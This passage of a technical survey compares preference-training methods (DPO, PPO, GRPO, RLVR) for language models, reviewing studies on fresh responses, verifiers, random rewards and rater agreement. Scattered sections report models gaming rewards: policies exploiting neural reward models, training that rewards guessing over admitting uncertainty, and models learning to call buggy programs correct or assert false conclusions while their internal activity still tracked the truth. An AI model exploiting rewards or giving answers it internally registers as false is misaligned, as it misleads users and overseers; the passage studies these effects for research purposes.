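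With these changes, PPO beat DPO on dialogue. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's response in 42% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 30%, with the rest tied. DPO did worse when the training pairs didn't resemble the model's own responses. On a safety dataset, DPO reached a 55.4% safety rate starting from a model with only general SFT, and 71.8% when the researchers first ran SFT on safe responses from the dataset. PPO reached 99.5% starting from the model with only general SFT. Several rounds of DPO on the model's own responses, with a reward model choosing the preferred ones, reached 99.9%, but a separate scoring model rated the resulting model's responses as much less helpful than PPO's.

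Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a broader comparison, with a 13-billion-parameter model, five preference datasets and 11 benchmarks. Both algorithms used the same comparisons. PPO was better on all five datasets, but only by 0.7 points on average:

| Skill | PPO minus DPO, in points |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
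| Factuality | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

PPO's coding advantage appeared with all five datasets, but its safety advantage came only from Chatbot Arena, which consists of volunteers' votes. Training on those votes made both models less safe, and DPO's safety fell much more than PPO's. On the other four datasets, the two algorithms were nearly equal on safety.

The choice of data affected scores far more than the choice of algorithm. With DPO alone, the average score ranged from 51.5 after training on one Chatbot Arena dataset to 61.0 after training on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness. The model scored 56.8 before this training, and several datasets lowered its score. A developer who can make only one improvement should probably improve the comparison pairs rather than switch to PPO.

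Neither study shows whether the DPO loss itself causes the remaining difference, because in the main comparisons only PPO trained on fresh responses.

### The same loss on old and new responses

The maths and chat runs by Lanchantin and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separate the effect of the loss from that of fresh responses. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the chat models on AlpacaEval and on ArenaHard, another benchmark of open-ended requests, and the results depend noticeably on the judge:

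| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | ArenaHard, GPT-4-1106 | ArenaHard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

On AlpacaEval, offline DPO improved the model by 26 points according to one judge and 7 according to the other. But online DPO beat offline DPO by a wide margin in every reported result.

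Llama itself had written the responses in the offline pairs just before training started. They went out of date as the policy changed, so offline DPO kept adjusting the probabilities of text that the policy was less and less likely to produce, and it never corrected any new mistakes. On chat prompts, updating the response-generating model every 5 or 10 steps worked about as well as updating it at every step, but updating it every 100 steps, which had worked for maths, made training unstable.

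So the gap is evidence against training on old responses, but little evidence against the DPO loss. With fresh responses, DPO matched GRPO on maths, where the 0.6-point difference is well within the standard errors, and beat it in three of the four chat columns. The loss still has weaknesses. DPO training sometimes diverged suddenly until the researchers changed an optimizer setting, and a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher average reward, as likelihood displacement shows.

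The online runs had two other advantages. The reward model or verifier scored every new response, so the policy received new labels as well as new text. Lanchantin and colleagues also updated the reference model along with the policy in some runs. Without these updates, the online DPO model's maths responses became very short and less accurate. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of new responses, new labels and, in some runs, reference model updates on one 8-billion-parameter model.

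People can't label new pairs at every training step, so online DPO on chat needs a reward model to label them, even though DPO was designed to remove that component.

### Why a reward model can help with the same data

A reward model trained on the same comparisons that DPO uses directly can't contain more information about the raters than those comparisons do, and sampling new responses doesn't add any human judgements. It therefore isn't obvious that the reward model should help. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO end up with the same policy under ideal conditions, mainly perfect optimization and a reward model that can represent exactly the same set of rewards as the policy.

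In practice they found a clear difference. They trained small Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO loss and the same settings throughout. The offline runs used human comparisons. For the online runs, they fitted a reward model to those same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries of each post from the starting policy, and paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports how often GPT-4o preferred the 1.4-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones:

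- Offline DPO won 49.7% of the time, or 52.2% with a second pass through the data.
- Online DPO from the SFT model won 56.1%.
- Online DPO on top of offline DPO won 59.3%, with no new human labels.

Swamy and colleagues think this happens because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. For apologies, a rule like "admit the mistake and don't make excuses" covers a lot of what raters want, but a policy that follows it has to get a hundred or more word choices right. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a few thousand comparisons may be enough to learn the rule but not how to write apologies that follow it. Training on the reward model then narrows the search to policies that are best under some simple rule. Offline DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons without following any simple rule.

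The researchers tested several other explanations first. Nearly tripling the amount of online data barely helped, though it should have if extra samples merely made optimization easier. The reward model kept its advantage even when all its training data came from one model, which is evidence against the idea that the advantage came from variety in the data. A reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy, which fits the idea that judging summaries is easier than writing them.

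The best test was to remove the difference in difficulty between writing and judging. For summaries of only two words, writing is hardly harder than judging, and online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. Another experiment measured quality by word overlap with a hidden reference summary. Judging by that standard requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can write it out. Online DPO didn't help here, scoring 0.352 compared with 0.354 for offline DPO.

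This is good evidence for the explanation, but only on one task with small models. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against it than against its rivals. The two-word experiment also changed more than the task's difficulty, because it used GPT-4o's comparisons instead of human ones. The puzzle doesn't arise in the same form for Lanchantin and colleagues' maths runs, because a verifier that checks new answers against the known ones adds information.

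### Pairs sorted by a verifier

The pairs used in DPO can be based on correctness rather than anyone's taste. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) paired correct solutions with incorrect ones to train Llama-2-70B-Chat on about 7,500 grade-school maths problems. In each round, the current model wrote 30 solutions per problem, and the researchers checked the final answers against the known ones and formed ten pairs per problem. The newly trained model then wrote the solutions for the next round. *LegalDrill* (2026) describes the same kind of loop for legal reasoning in small models, where pairs can also come from a stronger teacher model.

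Accuracy on new problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over the next three rounds. New solutions helped more than extra pairs from the old model. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised accuracy to 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after a second round.

These results depended on a term that Pang and colleagues added to the loss, which directly raises the log-probability of the chosen solution, averaged over its length. Plain DPO on the same first-round pairs reached only 61.8%, less than SFT on the dataset's own solutions (63.5%). The correct solutions became less likely during plain DPO but more likely with the extra term. The drop looks like likelihood displacement, and a correct and an incorrect solution from the same model may well be similar enough to cause it. Lanchantin and colleagues tried such a term in their online and semi-online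 maths runs and found no benefit. The chosen solutions weren't losing much probability in those runs, so there was little for the term to fix.

Xu and colleagues got poor results on code from DPO with verified pairs. They tested models on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, letting each model write 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten. The 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, it solved none, and much of its output was meaningless. With an iterative version of DPO, it solved 3.2%.

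On APPS, iterative DPO also left the model slightly worse than SFT had, even though the labels from test cases were almost perfect. The researchers sampled only five programs per problem, and often none of them passed. When none did, they used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response, so the model again trained on code it was unlikely to write itself. That may explain why these results are so much worse than those on maths, though harder problems could be part of the reason. PPO doesn't need to pair a passing program with a failing one, because each program gets its own reward, 10 if it passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't.

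## RLVR: rewarding answers that pass a check

RLVR checks each response against something people prepared before training, such as an answer key or a set of tests, rather than comparing responses with each other. Some tasks need much more of this preparation than others.

### Types of verifier

| Verifier | What it needs beforehand | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | A question with one short correct answer, and that answer | The final answer agrees with the reference |
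| Unit tests | Inputs with their expected outputs, and a safe place to run code | The program gives the expected outputs for those inputs |
| Proof checking in Lean | A formal statement of the theorem | The proof establishes that statement |
| Instruction check | A small program for each kind of constraint, such as a word limit | The response meets the constraint |

In answer matching, the verifier extracts the final answer from the response, normalizes it (by removing spaces, for example) and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) lists string rules, numerical tolerances and symbolic comparison as ways to test equivalence. A plain string comparison treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

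Extracting the answer can also go wrong. For grade-school problems, Lambert and colleagues took the final number in each response. If a correct response to the question about numbers divisible by 3 or 5 ended with "so 47 of the first 100 numbers qualify", this rule would extract 100 and give no reward. DeepSeek required answers in a fixed format, such as inside a box. This avoids the problem but makes the reward depend partly on formatting.

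Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs, and its core program, the kernel, checks every step. Nobody has to supply a reference proof, so training can reward a proof that no person has found. But somebody has to translate the theorem into Lean first, and as Gupta and Joshi point out, the kernel can't check whether the translation expresses the intended problem. Unit tests can show that a program is wrong, but a program that passes all of them may still fail on other inputs.

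Checking whether an answer meets the constraints in a prompt doesn't require a reference answer either. Lambert and colleagues made 14,973 training prompts by adding constraints to ordinary instructions, with a function to verify each kind of constraint.

When correct answers can take many forms, the verifier can also be a language model that compares the response with a reference answer. Every type of verifier sometimes accepts a wrong response or rejects a right one.

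### How GRPO turns passes and fails into updates

If a group of *G* responses to the same prompt has rewards *r*₁ to *r_G*, GRPO gives response *i* the advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to the counting question and two of them end in 47. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct solution gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

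GRPO gives every token in a response that response's advantage and uses the same clipping as PPO. It has no value model to estimate which words helped. If the verifier is a program, GRPO doesn't need a reward model either. That leaves two of PPO's four models, the policy and the reference model, or just the policy if there is no KL penalty.

Dividing by the standard deviation means that a reward of 10 for a correct answer gives the same advantages as a reward of 1. It also gives unusual results more weight. If only one solution in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65. If seven are correct, each gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65.

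If all eight solutions are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. This happens often on hard problems. A policy that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 0.99⁸ = 92% of groups, and with 16 attempts per group it will still fail them all in 85%. If it solves a problem half the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight are all correct or all wrong. With GRPO, the policy therefore learns mostly from problems it currently solves some of the time, and one variant, DAPO, discards groups that are all correct or all wrong.

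### What the objective asks for

With a reward of 1 or 0, the optimal policy from the DPO derivation multiplies the probability of every correct response by *e*^(1/β) and that of every wrong one by 1, then rescales. The odds of success therefore grow by *e*^(1/β):

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

With β = 0.5, the factor is *e*² ≈ 7.4. If the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time, its odds of success are 0.25. Multiplying them by the factor gives odds of 1.85, which is a success rate of 65%. With β = 0.05, the success rate would reach 99.8% even on a problem that the reference model solves once in a million attempts.

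Real training falls well short of this, because the policy can't learn from a one-in-a-million solution that it never samples. The formula also leaves the relative probabilities of correct responses unchanged, so if the reference model uses two valid methods for a problem, the best policy uses both in the same proportion. Any loss of variety among correct solutions must therefore come from the training procedure rather than the objective.

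### Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Tülu 3 experiments used 29,946 prompts, half of them maths problems and half instructions with checkable constraints. Training on each type improved scores on the matching test, though not always the average over all tests. Adding a reward model's score to the verifier's reward worked less well than using the verifier alone. Starting from a weaker SFT model gave the same reward on the training problems but usually lower test scores. Weakening the KL penalty let the policy drift further from its starting point, which typically lowered its average score.

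DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, which skipped SFT, with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning inside designated tags. The accuracy check compared maths answers with the reference and ran programs on test cases. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes extra compute (*DeepSeek-R1*). The run lasted 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, or 5.3 million responses in total, about 20 times as many as in InstructGPT's PPO stage.

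R1-Zero's score of 77.9% on the 2024 AIME comes from the version of the paper that *Nature* published in 2025. The original version reported 71.0%, which *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%.

R1-Zero's responses also grew much longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although neither reward directly scored this behaviour. Accuracy and length jumped when DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. The reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the rewards didn't penalise either problem.

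### Does RLVR add ability?

DeepSeek described R1-Zero as developing new reasoning strategies by itself. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether RLVR lets models solve new problems or just makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. It measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving that problem at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

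Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each of them 5% of the time. After RLVR, the model solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 47.5%, but its pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this crossover in maths, code and visual reasoning. The RLVR models were better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its RLVR version when each had 128 attempts. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained with SFT on R1's responses) solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested.

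With that many attempts, a model can reach some right answers by luck, so the researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved. They found valid reasoning for 24 of them. Luck is also unlikely to explain the results on code, where a program has to pass every test. There is less support for the claim that the base model could easily have produced the RLVR model's solutions, because the researchers tested it on only two AIME problems.

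Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute the conclusion. If one rollout in eight is correct on a problem, the success rate is probably near 1/8, and pass@256 is already indistinguishable from 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but still concentrates the policy on whichever solutions it happens to sample. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a maths dataset, almost all the benefit came in the first five. Between the fifth and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

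They also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but a larger number of previously solvable problems were lost, so the total number of solvable problems fell. The gains don't necessarily show new ability. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so it may already have been able to solve some of these problems on rare occasions.

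Their intervention is more convincing. They updated the policy only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. GRPO learns nothing from such groups, but they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average, so the policy could still learn to avoid its failed attempts. A refined version of the method matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, although its pass@1 was somewhat lower than GRPO's.

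*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses occur on problems the base model solves only occasionally. Its explanation is that the policy settles on a common wrong approach before sampling the rare correct one. This is consistent with the formula for the optimum, at which the rare correct approach would be more likely than in the base model.

Studies of models' internal activity have reached different conclusions about how much RLVR changes it. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 features linked to reasoning that were inactive in the first checkpoints and active by the end, and argues that RLVR built them from scratch. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concluded that RLVR changed models' outputs but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors. The two results are compatible, since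 most of a model's representations could stay the same while a few new ones appear.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so strictly speaking, RLVR can only make existing responses more or less likely. But if a solution goes from appearing once in a million attempts, too rarely to be useful, to appearing in half of them, the model has gained an ability by any ordinary standard. The experiments suggest that small RLVR runs produce some such gains but, without special care, more losses.

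These results don't settle what happens in large runs. Chen, Zheng and colleagues used about 7,500 problems and 1.2 million rollouts. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, reports that Beam, a model released in October 2026, used more than 100 million rollouts. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training could eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do.

### When random rewards work

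Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed that some models improve even if the reward is meaningless. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correct answers with progressively worse signals. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500:

| What earned the reward | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
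| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

The gains mostly disappeared on Llama and OLMo2 models, where rewarding by coin flip or rewarding wrong answers did little or made the models worse. The gains also shrank on newer problems. On the 2025 AIME, written after Qwen's training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

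Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code in its solutions. It did so in 65% of them, even though it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Solutions with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Under every reward in the table, the share with code rose to around 90% or more, although with correct rewards it later fell as the model got better at reasoning in words. Forcing each response to begin with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

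It's harder to explain why random rewards would favour code, since their average advantage is zero and the updates should cancel out. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping. If ε is 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1 before clipping stops it, but one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Behaviour that is already common therefore has more room to increase. In the original experiments, runs without clipping didn't reliably improve, though some did by chance.

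Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that this bias is too small to work as a learning signal. They found that clipping makes the policy more deterministic, but that this alone doesn't improve accuracy. They also saw gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models. They attribute the gains mainly to the model's accuracy, because when a model is usually right, random rewards reinforce fewer wrong answers. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) also reports gains with clipping switched off, but its reward depended on format and length, so it wasn't random.

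Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, Qwen never did so. When the researchers trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards gave steady gains, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that meaningless rewards push the model towards retrieving memorized answers.

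Memorized answers could also inflate a base model's pass@256 score, but they can't explain the whole crossover. Although Yue and colleagues relied mainly on Qwen2.5 for maths, they also found the crossover with Llama, on code, and on Minerva, where Wu and colleagues saw almost no sign of memorization.

It can't explain all the gains from random rewards either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found some on newly generated arithmetic problems. The paper compared two versions of the same OLMo-2 model, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when training had moved on to more task-focused text. Both versions trained on the same responses with the same random rewards. When they trained on responses written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When they trained on responses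 written by the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 and the later version gained 13.7. Only the model being trained differed within each comparison, so it must account for the difference in gains.

The prompt mattered as well. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. In the best of 32 runs, the score rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run scored above 23%. They conclude that the model already had skills it wasn't using, and that the prompt brought them out often enough for random updates to reinforce them.

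The averages were much lower than the best runs, and identifying which runs worked requires correct answers. This variation between runs may also reconcile the results with those of Wu and colleagues, because a method that sometimes works very well and often does nothing would look unstable. No single explanation covers all the experiments. Clipping, memorization and unused skills may each contribute, in proportions that depend on the model.

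These findings make many RLVR results on Qwen2.5 hard to interpret. A 20-point gain shows very little about the quality of the reward unless the same training with random rewards does clearly worse. Part of the gain may also come from learning the expected answer format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least exceed the gain from putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

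### What a final-answer check misses

Up to 100, there are 33 multiples of 3, 20 multiples of 5, and 6 multiples of both, so 33 + 20 − 6 = 47 numbers are divisible by 3 or 5. A solution that miscounts the first two as 32 and 21 also reaches 47, because the errors cancel. The verifier rewards it, and GRPO then makes every token in it more likely, including the errors. A sound solution with a slip in the last line gets a negative advantage on every token.

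Over many problems this partly corrects itself, because valid methods reach right answers more often than invalid ones. Hard problems are the exception, because correct answers are rare and a larger share of them come from luck. Yue and colleagues read solutions to the AIME problems that models solved less than 5% of the time. The RLVR model reached the right answer on six of these problems, but only four of the six had at least one solution with valid reasoning.

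A pass-or-fail reward also gives "I don't know" a 0, the same as a wrong answer, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward. Suppose a policy outputs "I don't know" seven times and guesses correctly once. The guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each "I don't know" gets −0.38, so training makes the policy guess more.

An obvious remedy is to give some reward for "I don't know". *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied rewards of this kind. If a correct answer gets a reward of *r*, "I don't know" gets *b* and the model is right with probability *p*, then the average reward for answering is *pr*. Answering is the better choice when *pr* > *b*. With *r* = 1 and *b* = 0.3, the model should answer whenever it has more than a 30% chance of being right.

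In practice, the reward for a model saying it doesn't know is easy to get wrong. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small Qwen model on grade-school maths, where about 70% of the answers it gave were right. No run collapsed as long as answering earned more reward on average. But when the reward for saying it didn't know was high enough, the model answered at most a fifth of the test problems and gave up on many it could have solved.

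The same problem appears whenever a verifier can check only one of two verdicts. In another experiment, models had to say whether a program was correct. They could prove that it was buggy by giving an input on which it failed, but training rewarded the answer "correct" without any check, to imitate bugs that tests miss. If that reward was too high, training favoured calling buggy programs correct. If the reward for a proven bug was far higher, the models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

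A similar collapse occurred on logic puzzles, where the model learned to claim that a conclusion followed from the given facts when it didn't. A simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activity before training could still distinguish true claims from false ones.

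## How subjective and how accurate each signal is

When people call preference data subjective and verifier rewards objective, "subjective" can mean several things. Suppose two raters choose different drafts of a birthday apology to a friend. One may want a short message and the other a warm one. Or one may have made a mistake, such as missing that a draft gets the friend's name wrong. If both are following written instructions, their labels also depend on what the person who wrote them chose to count as better.

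Adding raters averages out mistakes but can't settle differences in taste, and extra labels don't help if the instructions ask for the wrong thing. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement in language data, lists ambiguous text and unclear tasks as further causes of disagreement. It also distinguishes systematic variation between raters, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. Using a program to check answers keeps raters' taste out of the scoring, but the program still makes errors, and someone has to choose what it checks.

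### How often raters agree

The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Unskilled labelling doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons.

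An agreement rate of 73% doesn't mean that each rater is right 73% of the time. Suppose most people favour one response in each pair, and each rater independently picks it with probability *p*. Two raters agree if both pick it or if neither does:

$$P(\text{agree})=p^2+(1-p)^2$$

With *p* = 0.73, two raters would agree only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27² = 0.606). For 73% agreement, *p* has to be about 0.84.

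By the same calculation, a reward model that always picked the favoured response would match a single rater's label only 84% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models matched the labels of contractors in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. If *p* is 0.84, a match rate of 72.4% means that the reward model picks the favoured response about 83% of the time, roughly as often as one contractor does. The small drop for the remaining group suggests that the models mostly learned preferences the contractors shared.

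In the summary data, taking the majority of three labels per pair raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the 78% that the formula predicts. But the formula gives the same result whether the minority labels are mistakes or real preferences for the other response, so agreement rates alone can't be used to distinguish the two.

Newer figures show that expert agreement varies by subject. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), at least three experts, all with a master's degree or higher, compared each pair of long research reports. They agreed 71.4% of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law. If chance agreement is 50%, these correspond to about 67% and 75% agreement, so even in law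 the experts often disagreed. One reason may be that the researchers had already removed reports with evident factual errors, which left pairs that were harder to judge.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher kappas: 0.897 for code, 0.896 for general prompts, 0.894 for science and mathematics, and 0.857 for prompts in languages other than English. These come from filtered data, for which the researchers collected three to five ratings per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. This filtering probably makes the training data cleaner, but it also removes most of the disagreement that kappa is supposed to measure. On unfiltered data, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.389 for an earlier dataset in the HelpSteer series and 0.268 for a different dataset,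 MultiPref.

### Why raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues used the individual labels behind these two datasets to find out what the disagreements were about. Raters preferred different responses in 24% of the pairs in the first dataset, HelpSteer2, and 39% in MultiPref, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read a sample of 50 such pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair:

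| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one case, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described such a server and the other displayed a command prompt, both reasonable readings of the request.

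Most of the disagreement therefore came from taste or ambiguity. The "errors" row includes differences in judgment as well as carelessness, because raters can notice the same error and differ on how much it matters. The percentages are rough because the samples are small and the researchers agreed only moderately with each other about the causes (kappa was about 0.59).

### What a single score loses

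A reward model gives each response one score, whoever the reader is. Suppose 60% of users want short answers and 40% want detailed ones, and everyone is certain of their choice. The Bradley–Terry model fits a gap of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 between the two scores. It would fit the same gap if every user mildly preferred short answers and chose them 60% of the time.

Training then exaggerates the majority's preference. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the short answer by *e*^4.05, or about 58. If the reference model wrote both kinds equally often, the trained policy would write the short one 98% of the time. It would match the 60/40 split only with β = 1, which is far higher than developers normally use.

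Reward models often fail to capture disagreement between raters. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, then measured the gap between its scores for the two responses in new pairs. The average gap was 1.57 when raters agreed on the better response and 0.86 when most of them called it a tie. When raters strongly preferred opposite responses, the gap should have been small, but it was 1.34. Training on every rater's label instead of the combined one didn't solve the problem. Reward models that predicted a range of scores for each response were better at distinguishing pairs that divided raters from pairs they agreed on.

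This experiment measured differences between individual raters but didn't group them by nationality, age or politics, so it doesn't show whose preferences a single score overrides. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that labels from members of a minority group should perhaps count for more when the text disproportionately affects that group.

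"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" also reports that OpenAI made many of the choices itself. Its researchers wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about edge cases, and selected contractors partly by how well they agreed with the researchers. Most of the prompts came from customers, and for most of the project OpenAI selected those customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. The 73% agreement is therefore among people whom one company had selected and instructed, and the general public might agree less.

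### How often verifiers are wrong

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured both for three popular rule-based maths verifiers on four training datasets. Precision was at least 0.99 throughout. Average recall was 0.86, 0.92 and 0.93, so the verifiers rejected between 7% and 14% of correct answers on average. One rejected the correct answer 45° because the reference answer was written as π/4.

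(GPT-4o decided which answers really matched. Its verdicts agreed closely with people's, but they only establish that a response agrees with the answer key, which may itself be wrong.)

Recall was lower on harder problems and for stronger models. On general science questions, whose answers take more varied forms, it was only 0.35 to 0.58. The checker's configuration also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same mathematically equivalent rewrites.

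These rejections limit how much a model improves in training. When Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck every answer the rules had rejected, the trained policy's average maths score rose from 55.0 to 57.3. Training longer with the rules alone didn't close the gap.

Unit tests tend to make the opposite error and pass incorrect programs. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) checked programs against only the public tests that come with competition problems. Of the programs that passed, about 20% were wrong on CodeContests, 25% on LiveCodeBench and 65% on TACO.

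The TACO figure is surprising because the dataset's public tests caught 88% of the wrong programs written by the smaller of two models. It arises because this model rarely wrote a correct program. The published rates imply that out of 1,000 programs, about 62 were correct and 938 were wrong. All 62 correct programs passed, but so did about 113 of the wrong ones. Even a fairly good test suite can reward more wrong programs than correct ones if the problems are hard enough.

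A failed test is much stronger evidence than a pass, so Xu, He and colleagues tried training models only on failed responses. Their method makes those responses less likely and uses passes only to set the weight of each group of responses. Across code, logic and maths benchmarks, the smaller model trained this way solved 52.9% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 48.9% after GRPO and 46.9% before training.

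The answer key can also be wrong. If its author takes "divisible by 3 or 5" to exclude numbers divisible by both, the key will list 41 instead of 47 as the answer to the counting question, and the verifier will reject every response that uses the usual reading. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 (62%).

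How many errors people find depends on what they look for. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) cites one audit that found errors in 52% of BIRD's evaluation items and another that found errors in 18.2% of a subset of BIRD's training problems. A version of the evaluation data that corrected only the reference queries, and kept the mistakes and ambiguities in the questions, changed 16.1% of the items.

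### Comparing verifiers with one number

Precision depends on how often the policy is right, as the TACO example shows. To describe the verifier itself, researchers often use Youden's index:

$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

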